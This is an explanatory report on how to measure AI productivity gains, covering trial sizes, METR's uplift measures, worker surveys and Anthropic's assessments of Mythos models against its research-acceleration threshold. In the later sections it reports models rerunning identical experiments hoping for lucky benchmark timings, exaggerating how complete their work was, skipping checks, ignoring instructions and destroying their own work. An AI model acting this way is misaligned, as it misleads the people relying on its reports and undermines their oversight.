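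The team should hide the models' names, which is impossible when comparing AI with no AI. The tool can call them A and B, switch between them automatically, and use the same harness for both. Each model should have prompts that suit it, since old prompts can hide part of a gain. People may still recognise a model by its style or speed, so the team should ask them at the end to guess which was which. If they usually guess correctly, their opinions are not really blind, although the measured times are still useful.

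The simplest way to measure time on tasks done with agents is to record both the minutes a person spends on each task and the hours until it is finished. A new version that reasons for longer but needs less supervision could reduce the person's time while increasing the time to completion. Which figure matters more depends on whether staff time or the deadline is the tighter constraint.

Saving time is also of little use if the work gets worse. Reviewers who don't know which version helped should grade the results, and timing should continue until the work passes review, as in METR's first trial. Otherwise, a version that quickly produces poor code would look like an improvement. The team should count every task under the version assigned to it, even if someone abandoned the task or finished it with the other version. If people gave up more often with one version, leaving out those tasks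 would make that version look better than it was.

Finally, the programmers should estimate after each task how much time the AI saved them. The team can then compare these estimates with the measured difference between the versions to learn how far to trust its impressions of the next upgrade.

### How many tasks a trial needs

The main obstacle is that tasks vary so much in length. If s is the share of time that the new version saves and σ is the standard deviation of log task time, the number of tasks needed for each version is:

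n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / [ln(1 − s)]²

The first two numbers have the same meaning as in the formula for success rates. Suppose σ is 0.8, so that about two thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one. To detect a saving of 10%, the team then needs:

n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.64 / 0.0111 ≈ 900

Forecasts reduce this number because they account for some of the variation in how long tasks take. The interval in METR's first trial implies a spread of about 0.62 after adjusting for the programmers' forecasts. The table shows what a team would need with and without forecasts of that quality.

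| Time saved by the new version | Tasks per version, no forecasts (σ = 0.8) | Tasks per version, with forecasts (σ = 0.62) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,800 | 2,300 |
| 10% | 900 | 540 |
| 20% | 200 | 120 |
| 30% | 80 | 47 |
| 45% | 28 | 17 |

The saving in the last row is about the size of the one in METR's pilot. The numbers apply only if tasks are independent, so a team with only a few programmers or one large project would need more tasks.

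Without forecasts, a trial needs about 1,800 tasks to detect a 10% time saving, more than twice as many as METR collected from 57 programmers. If each task takes two hours, that is 3,600 hours of work. The team would have done most of this work anyway, so the trial's main burdens are record-keeping, reviews and delay. Twenty programmers who each submit five suitable tasks a week would need 18 weeks, or about 11 with good forecasts.

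Benchmarks avoid part of this problem by giving both versions the same questions. At work, a bug only needs to be fixed once, and a programmer who repeated a task would already know the answer. A team can pay different people to do the same task, as METR did in its pilot, but differences between those people add noise.

Almost no team can run enough tasks to detect the time saved by a small upgrade. If the 8% yearly reduction in task time that Merali found were spread evenly over the year, the ten weeks between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 would have cut task time by 1.6%, and detecting that would take about 39,000 tasks per version. Progress has probably been faster since Merali's study, but a team will usually learn more by comparing versions released six months or a year apart.

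A smaller trial can still be useful for checking an extreme claim. With 200 tasks per version and no forecasts, the margin of error is about 15% to 17% either way. If the measured times were equal, the team could reject both a supplier's promise that the new version saves 30% and a colleague's complaint that it makes everything take a third longer.

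## From faster tasks to more valuable work

Even a trial that measures working time perfectly can't show how much more useful work people get done. When a model makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, including some they wouldn't have bothered with otherwise. So someone can truthfully report that a model triples their speed while their employer gets much less than three times the value from their work.

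### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026, METR distinguished three kinds of uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a person can do. "Old tasks" are what a person would do on a typical day without AI, and "new tasks" are what the person chooses to do once AI is available.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
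- Uplift in value is the value of what the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they would produce without it, when they are free to choose their tasks in both cases.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. If the engineer still splits the day evenly, they now finish four documents and eight pull requests.

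With AI, the old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, so their uplift is 8/6, a gain of 33%. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it, so their uplift is 12/8, a gain of 50%. The gain in value depends on how much the engineer's team needs each kind of work. METR assumes that value equals √(documents × pull requests), so neither kind is worth anything without the other. Under this assumption, value rises 41%, from 4 to about 5.7.

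In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now finishes four of each. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI, and the new day's work would take 24 hours without it.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
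| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

In the second case, the engineer could correctly say that today's work would have taken three days without AI, but that work is worth only a little over twice as much as before.

### When the order holds

The gain in value lies between the other two gains because of what the engineer could have done instead. In the first example, the engineer could have used eight hours with AI to do 1.33 times the old mix of tasks. The engineer chose a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least 1.33 times the old work. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new mix in eight hours. The engineer did the old tasks instead, so the new work can be worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old work. Economists have long used the same argument to measure the cost of living when shoppers change what they buy in response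 to prices.

The proof in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) requires that a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value, that AI makes no task slower, and that doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. People must also know how much AI helps with each task.

If people are wrong about which tasks AI speeds up, the order of the three measures can reverse. Suppose the engineer believes AI speeds up pull requests, but each one takes 1.25 hours with AI instead of one. The engineer therefore spends six hours on 4.8 pull requests and two hours on two documents. The old tasks would have taken nine hours with AI, a loss of 11%. The loss on the new tasks is 15%, and the value of the day's work falls by 23%. The programmers in METR's first trial made this kind of mistake.

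METR lists other reasons the order may not hold. People may spend time on a tool now because they expect to benefit later, and employers find it hard to reward the most valuable work. There is also no standard way to divide a day into tasks.

The three measures can also compare a new version with an old one, rather than AI with no AI. In METR's pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, everyone worked on the same script, so nobody could switch to other tasks. The speedup it found therefore doesn't show how much more valuable a month's work would be with Fable 5 when people could choose their tasks.

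### Tasks that people do only because they are cheap

The gap between speed and value is largest for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two began building personal apps with Claude Code when Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools had also made the work faster, but not enough to make it worthwhile. He had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him, even though doing months of work in minutes can feel like an enormous gain in productivity.

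Some version changes may also feel like a leap because a moderate improvement can make a whole class of tasks worth doing for the first time. The user then compares the minutes a task takes now with the months it would once have taken.

METR gives an example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.9. The academic's choices show only that the website is worth more than four hours of other work and less than 120. If it is worth barely more than four hours, the academic has gained almost nothing.

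Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, including data dashboards, documentation and exploratory experiments. For most kinds of task, staff reported spending slightly less time but producing considerably more. The company could not tell what they did with the time they saved.

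Some of this extra work is clearly useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Customers benefit from fewer errors, but Anthropic had long put off this kind of cleanup, so it probably didn't consider the fixes worth four years of an engineer's salary.

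Estimates for the whole economy can go wrong in a similar way. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude raises productivity by roughly 17%, based on people using it for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and an 80% cut in the time those tasks take. METR objects that the 80% comes from requests people chose to send to Claude. A translator may give Claude only the paragraphs it handles well, so the rest of the translator's work may not see the same saving.

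### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about speed and value. They included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. One of the three value questions was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

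The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had predicted that the figure for value would be lower, but had expected a larger difference. Two of the value questions should have produced almost the same answer but did not, so wording can noticeably change the result.

Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 in March 2027. By these figures, a year of new models and growing experience raised the value of their work by about half. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and such memories may be no more accurate than estimates made at the time.

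METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have made more realistic estimates because they knew that programmers in METR's first trial had overestimated their speed. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

METR then examined the seven people who had answered at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions:

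- Two had published some of the work, and METR was confident that both had overstated its value.
- Two others described abilities that METR doubted current AI agents had.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.
- The other two gave too little information to judge.

This check covered only the most extreme answers, so it doesn't show that the median is too high. METR considers averages of this size plausible, but suspects that people might have given lower numbers if they had thought longer.

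The sample is also far from representative. METR recruited participants through GitHub, X, university and conference directories, and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed took part, and people who finish a long survey about AI may have unusually strong views on it. METR paid about 70% of the participants, $200 each on average.

### Estimating value from the amount of code

A company's records can replace people's estimates of their own speed, but someone still has to estimate how much the recorded activity is worth. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day, on average, as they had up to 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

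In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used the eightfold rise to estimate Anthropic's labour acceleration, the factor by which staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. Kwa began with a standard economic formula:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median of people's answers. If AI helps only with code and the amount of other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

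This formula assumes a specific degree to which code can substitute for other work, but changing that assumption has little effect on the result. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding as it got faster. The amount of code could then have risen eightfold only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers would spend most of their time coding, and a speedup of about 5 times would explain the same rise. Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases.

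The share of time spent coding matters much more. With the same formula, a share of 30% gives a factor of 1.9, and a share of 70% gives 4.3. Kwa acknowledged substantial uncertainty about this share but used one half throughout.

AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. Ten programmers in METR's first trial wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, the square root of which is about 2.1. When Kwa also allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, the result was between 1.84 and 2.08.

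Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level, although newer models did not seem much wordier. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush found it plausible that AI had doubled a researcher's output, but objected to relying so heavily on one measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. By Kwa's formula, that would multiply research output by only about 1.6.

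Rush's concern about low-value code is hard to dismiss, because Kwa had noticed such code at METR. One example was a tool that mapped all the dependencies between a project's tasks. In another case, people redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Researchers may also write more code because coding has become more fun. Kwa's method assumes that they divide their time to benefit research most, so it would count some of this extra code as progress.

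The estimate of 2.5 could also be too low. If AI made other work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2. In a poll, Anthropic's research staff estimated that their own output had increased about fourfold, though the company considered the poll somewhat too optimistic. Research as a whole speeds up less than its staff's work because it also depends on computing power.

### Where the work piles up

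When AI speeds up one stage of a job, unfinished work can pile up at the next. Anthropic says human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of engineers' work at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 to compare companies that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the increase in finished tasks was too small to distinguish from zero, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12%. Tasks also hadn't become noticeably larger, at least by an estimate of how long each would take.

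Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review, because reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to more revisions. Part of the difference might have appeared even without this bottleneck, since writing code is only part of the job. If engineers spend half their time coding, Kwa's formula turns a 30% rise in code into a 14% rise in output, slightly above the limit of 12%. The study can't show whether companies that adopted AI early would have developed like other companies if they hadn't adopted it. It also averages over everyone at a company, including people who rarely used the tools.

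Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group. The scientists reported saving an average of just under seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. The average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

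Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on it has about five left.

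About 44% of the scientists said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to test a predicted protein in the laboratory. The same improvement in a model's ideas could therefore produce new results quickly in mathematics but mostly add to the backlog of untested hypotheses in biology.

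Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses on that waiting list, though he suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which may save time but lead to less important discoveries. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Google also has an interest in finding that AI helps.

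OpenAI's evidence from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT is less direct. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A new version that is better at those tasks could save many scientists time without getting them results any sooner, if they still have to wait for their experiments.

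### What to ask after a version change

Surveys often ask how many hours AI saves, but the answers are hard to compare over time. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports on a survey by the software company Atlassian. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, even though models improved. The tools may have created more work elsewhere, or different developers may have answered each year. Some developers may have forgotten how long their work took without AI.

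After a version change, a company should therefore name the old version in the question and ask about value. It could put these questions to the people who use the model:

1. How long would you have needed with the old version to produce work as valuable as last month's?
2. Which pieces of work did you finish last month that you would have finished later, done worse or not done at all with the old version?
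3. Who used each of them, and for what?
4. What did you spend less time on?

The second and third questions ask for specific outputs that someone else can check. METR could judge two of the extreme answers it received only because the work was public. If an engineer reports a threefold gain and lists four dashboards, the company can check whether anyone opened them. The fourth question helps show whether the new work replaced something more useful.

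METR also recommends asking managers, who may have a more realistic view of what a team produces. They see costs that individuals miss. In the Atlassian survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output. But managers can be too optimistic about how much time AI saves them personally. People Matters describes a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers in which 19% of executives, but only 2% of non-managers, said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week. Surveys should therefore ask managers about their team's finished work, not their own time.

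Executives' estimates for a whole company can be much smaller than individuals' estimates for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives, who on average credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025, according to the survey's appendix. Respondents to METR's survey reported much larger gains, but the two results are compatible because most of the executives' companies used AI only lightly, while METR's respondents were mostly programmers and researchers. A company can compare the two views properly by asking executives and employees the same questions, as *Firm Data on AI* (2026) did in the United States.

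The company should ask the same people again after a few months and keep the survey short, since many of METR's respondents complained of fatigue. It can also ask how much they would have to be paid to go back to the old version for a month, though hypothetical answers to such questions are unreliable. METR's median respondent claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, and some named more than their whole estimated salary. METR suggests making the choice real by taking away some people's access, which after a version change would mean moving them back to the old model.

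## How Anthropic judged whether its models speed up AI research

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed the company's capability threshold for speeding up AI research. On most of Anthropic's research tests, the model matched or beat skilled people. Staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. But when the company followed up early claims that the model had made major contributions to research, it found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

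### What counts as crossing the threshold

The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two conditions, and meeting either one is enough. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one.

Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which models help build better models, and it wants the threshold to be crossed early in that loop. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so a company that progressed faster because it hired more people or bought more chips would not cross the threshold. Anthropic also distinguishes the pace of progress from researchers' productivity. If every researcher wrote twice as much code, AI would not improve twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power and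 each improvement tends to take more research than the last.

### Research tasks that had become too easy

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks. A model that failed them presumably lacked skills needed to speed up AI research. For each task, the company set threshold scores that corresponded to a number of hours of skilled human work.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Highest human mark listed |
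|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a program for an AI chip | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speed up the training of a language model | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Write a compiler (share of hard tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |

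Mythos Preview beat every mark except the one for the compiler, although Anthropic claims that it beat the top human mark on all the tasks. The company no longer used these results in its decision and published them only to compare models.

The five tasks are not very reliable for comparing models. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on three of them, although it was the stronger model overall. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the first task, more than Mythos Preview reached with the standard harness.

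An outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find those four. But the problem gave quick, clear feedback on each attempt, which most AI research does not. The model still judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

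### What the staff said

Because the tasks were saturated, Anthropic relied more on the people who used the model. It asked 18 of them about the model's strengths and limits. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its harness. The weaknesses respondents named included difficulty managing a vague, week-long task, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking its own work.

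Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 describe similar surveys.

| Model | People asked | Saw a replacement for an entry-level researcher | Reported productivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | 0 | Median 2×, mean 3.2× |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | 1 | Geometric mean about 4× |

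The rise from zero to one means very little. Even if the 18 people had been a random sample, the true share of staff who agreed could be anywhere from almost none to 27%. Anthropic had also changed its procedure. At the previous release, it talked to respondents to clarify the question, and the numbers went down. It expected the same to happen with Mythos Preview but skipped the conversations.

The productivity figures are just as unreliable. The mean fell from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 even though the model had improved and the median stayed the same. In a group of 16, one person who answers 8× instead of 2× raises the mean by almost 0.4. The figure for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean, which is less affected by very high answers than an ordinary mean is, so the rise to 4× probably reflects a real change in staff's impressions. Anthropic did not publish the question or how many people answered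 it.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines the argument about Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's February Risk Report. That argument rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff, which METR considered little evidence about the risk. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could automate all of it.

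For Mythos Preview, the most important evidence was the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees, observed their work and concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic considered this judgement informed but admitted that its basis is hard to show to outsiders, because the model does so well on any task clear enough to serve as a test.

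To give some idea of that basis, the company described three failures from everyday use:

- A user asked for a tutorial on computer chips and caught four separate factual errors in the session, some of them after asking the model to check its facts.
- Asked whether Anthropic's own interface accepts two user messages in a row, the model gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other. A quick test, which the user had to request, showed that the second was wrong.
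- While making a program faster, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement.

A benchmark that scores only the final result could miss all of these problems, and in the last case it might have rewarded the model. Anthropic said the examples were typical and that such problems had persisted for months, even though several employees were working on them full time. But Anthropic chose the examples itself, so they illustrate its judgement but don't test it.

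### A steeper trend

The second condition is about the pace of progress, which Anthropic measured with its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. It plotted the scores of models that set a new company record against their release dates, then fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. It divided the later slope by the earlier one, so a result of 2 would mean scores were rising twice as fast as before.

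The company tried three dates for the break between the lines and got results from 1.86 to 4.3, so whether the pace appeared to have doubled depended only on which date it chose.

The range is so wide because the estimate depends on the length of the period measured. Suppose a company's models gain one point a month for a year, and then a model released two months after the last one gains six points instead of two. The pace over those two months is three times the old one, but over the last six months it is only about 1.7 times, because that period includes four ordinary months. The test also can't distinguish a single jump from the start of a faster trend, so Anthropic could not tell in April which one it had seen.

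Anthropic intended this measure mainly to rule out acceleration. If scores had stayed on the old trend, the company would have been reasonably sure that AI was not speeding up its progress. A steeper trend could have causes other than AI, so the company had to look for them.

### Why Anthropic decided the threshold was uncrossed

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress.

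Human researchers had made the advances behind the jump. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the models available at the time had given them little help. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details are sensitive. It shared more of them with external reviewers. People can misjudge how much AI helped them, but the programmers in METR's first trial overestimated its help, so that trial gives no reason to think that Anthropic's researchers underestimated it.

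The slope also measures past progress. Any help AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the jump can't show how much Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.

Anthropic estimated that the reported fourfold increase in productivity made overall progress less than twice as fast, since AI assistance doesn't give researchers more computing power for experiments. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or around 40 times.

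Finally, Anthropic checked several claims, made by staff in the first weeks, that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different from what they had described. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, reconstructing the full timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the positive claims biases the result, since nobody looked for contributions that staff had underestimated.

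The last reason best shows how an impression can differ from an outcome, because Anthropic compared the two for the same pieces of work. Still, it held its overall conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model" and wrote that its capability assessments increasingly depended on subjective judgement.

### Greenblatt's objection

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that two of Anthropic's numbers could not both be right if "productivity" meant labour acceleration, which Greenblatt considered the word's most natural meaning. In that sense, staff who are four times as productive do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

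To convert labour acceleration into progress, Greenblatt starts from an assumption. If researchers worked X times as fast and also had X times as much computing power for experiments, their methods would improve X times as fast. When the two grow by different amounts, each counts according to its exponent:

progress in methods = (labour acceleration)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, fourfold labour acceleration makes methods improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times, as fast. But better methods account for only about two thirds of AI progress by Greenblatt's estimate. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. So the overall effect is:

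overall progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

That is close to Anthropic's threshold of 2. To reach 2, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires a labour acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. Greenblatt understands that the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, would require an acceleration of around 8. Anthropic's figure for the required acceleration was about 40.

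The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies the same formula to all three. The first row uses the exponent that would make Anthropic's figure of 40 correct.

| Exponent for labour | Overall progress at 1.55× labour acceleration | Overall progress at 4× | Labour acceleration needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (implied by Anthropic's figure) | 1.08× | 1.27× | 40× |
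| 0.3 | 1.09× | 1.34× | 21× |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's best guess) | 1.18× | 1.76× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 1.24× | 2.09× | 3.7× |

With an exponent of 0.7, a true fourfold acceleration would already have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic's figure requires an exponent slightly below the range that Greenblatt finds plausible. Part of the gap may arise because Greenblatt's formula gives the immediate effect on progress without accounting for research getting harder, while Anthropic expects this to reduce what faster staff can achieve.

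Greenblatt did not believe the threshold had been crossed, because the fourfold figure seemed much too high. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that labour acceleration was about 1.55-fold, or about 1.75-fold for research engineering alone. By the formula, a 1.55-fold acceleration would make progress only 18% faster. Greenblatt also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

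People could honestly answer 4 if they were answering a different question. They may have reported their uplift on new tasks, including ones they did only because they took little effort with AI. Or they may have imagined a company with four times as many employees, which is much less valuable than one whose employees work four times as fast.

Greenblatt also criticised the argument that the slope is backward-looking, because if weaker models had already accelerated Anthropic's research, a stronger one should accelerate it more. His point is correct, but it matters only if AI caused part of the jump, which Anthropic denies.

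### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is about how much AI speeds up the staff's work and how much that speedup accelerates progress. Even a perfect survey would measure only the first.

A better survey would still help. Redwood Research proposes that Anthropic publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, or that an outside organisation run the same survey at several AI companies. Greenblatt would rather ask employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than a representative sample. This would reduce confusion about the question, but people who have thought a lot about AI progress may also share strong views on it. Asking everyone to estimate both labour acceleration and the time saved on last week's tasks would show whether they can tell the two apart.

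Records of finished work provide another estimate. In July, METR (2026) published Kwa's code-based figure of about 2.5. With an exponent of 0.55, that figure gives overall progress about 1.4 times as fast as without AI, which is well below the threshold but well above what Greenblatt's guess in April implied.

For the second quantity, Anthropic could publish the calculation behind its figure of 40 or let outsiders review it privately, as Greenblatt suggests. The exponent is hard to measure because AI companies usually add staff and computing power at the same time. A company could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their results. If the teams with more computing power made much faster progress, computing power would be the main constraint and Anthropic's high figure would be more believable.

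### Mythos 5 and the August Risk Report

Anthropic did not need to repeat the whole analysis for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, since both were weaker than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was stronger, so Anthropic assessed it directly and again found that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. On the company's index, Mythos 5 stood about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had. That gap should have grown if each model had been speeding up the development of the next.

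Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August. The company saw signs of acceleration in AI research but was less sure of its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. The report also revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, which staff used heavily and considered a noticeable improvement.

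The company had also built a new test, CoBench, from problems its engineers had solved. A model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents from before the solution, and has to find the cause of the problem. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

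In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which should have put that model at a disadvantage, but it still beat its successor, Mythos 5. On the general index, Mythos 5 was ahead of Mythos Preview, and Model 2 led by only 1.5 points, which thezvi estimates is about a month of progress. The index therefore doesn't reflect most of Model 2's improvement at this kind of work.

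CoBench is much closer to researchers' actual work than the old tasks were, but it tests only diagnosis, and researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving. Anthropic set the 85% threshold by its own judgement. A score below 85% is useful evidence that a model can't replace the research staff, but a higher score wouldn't show that it can.

According to thezvi, the August document says Anthropic most fears a period in which automated research multiplies the effective scale of AI by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. A doubling of the pace is only an early warning by comparison. Anthropic sometimes had very little evidence about acceleration in other technologies. For example, one person it interviewed estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%.

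### Mythos 5.1 in September

Anthropic did not run the old research tasks when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one trained network, on 1 September. The system card defines a "competitive cost" for replacing Anthropic's staff as one within a factor of five. The company again found that neither condition was met, though it described Mythos 5.1's weaknesses as more modest than those of some earlier models. Staff most often saw the model state guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerate how complete its work was, skip important checks or ignore instructions. It took fewer reckless actions than earlier models, and the largest remaining group of these involved destroying its own work.

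On CoBench, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, but Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for the same kind of work. Anthropic suspected that the score was misleading, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 carries out shorter investigations with the same token budget. Trusting the staff's impression over the score made the model look more capable, so Anthropic was not choosing the evidence that favoured a release.

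By September, newer results had also changed how Anthropic interpreted the steep trend. Mythos 5.1 was about as far above the old trend line as other recent models, and the gains since April matched the long-term pace. Anthropic now thinks Mythos Preview brought a one-time jump that raised the line without making it steeper.

This is probably right, but the measure is too imprecise to rule out a moderate acceleration. Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, each with a 95% interval 9 to 11 points wide. If scores normally rise 1.5 points a month, three months at double that pace would add only 4.5 extra points. Some of the error may cancel when the scores are compared, but not necessarily enough to detect a change that small.

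Anthropic has other indicators of acceleration, but it keeps many of them secret, and they are slow to reflect recent changes. It believes that using its own models has been key to maintaining the current rate of progress. If research is getting harder, AI could be contributing more and more while the rate of progress stays constant. That would not meet the threshold as thezvi quotes it, which requires progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI began to accelerate research.

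METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had access to the model for ten working days, but based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models for tasks like this. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on open-ended research and judging conceptual arguments.

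METR concluded that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because such work depends more on foresight and judgement than on fast feedback. It expected Mythos 5.1 to raise productivity more than Mythos Preview had, but suspected that the fourfold figure from April was too high. It agrees with Greenblatt on this, but made no estimate of its own.

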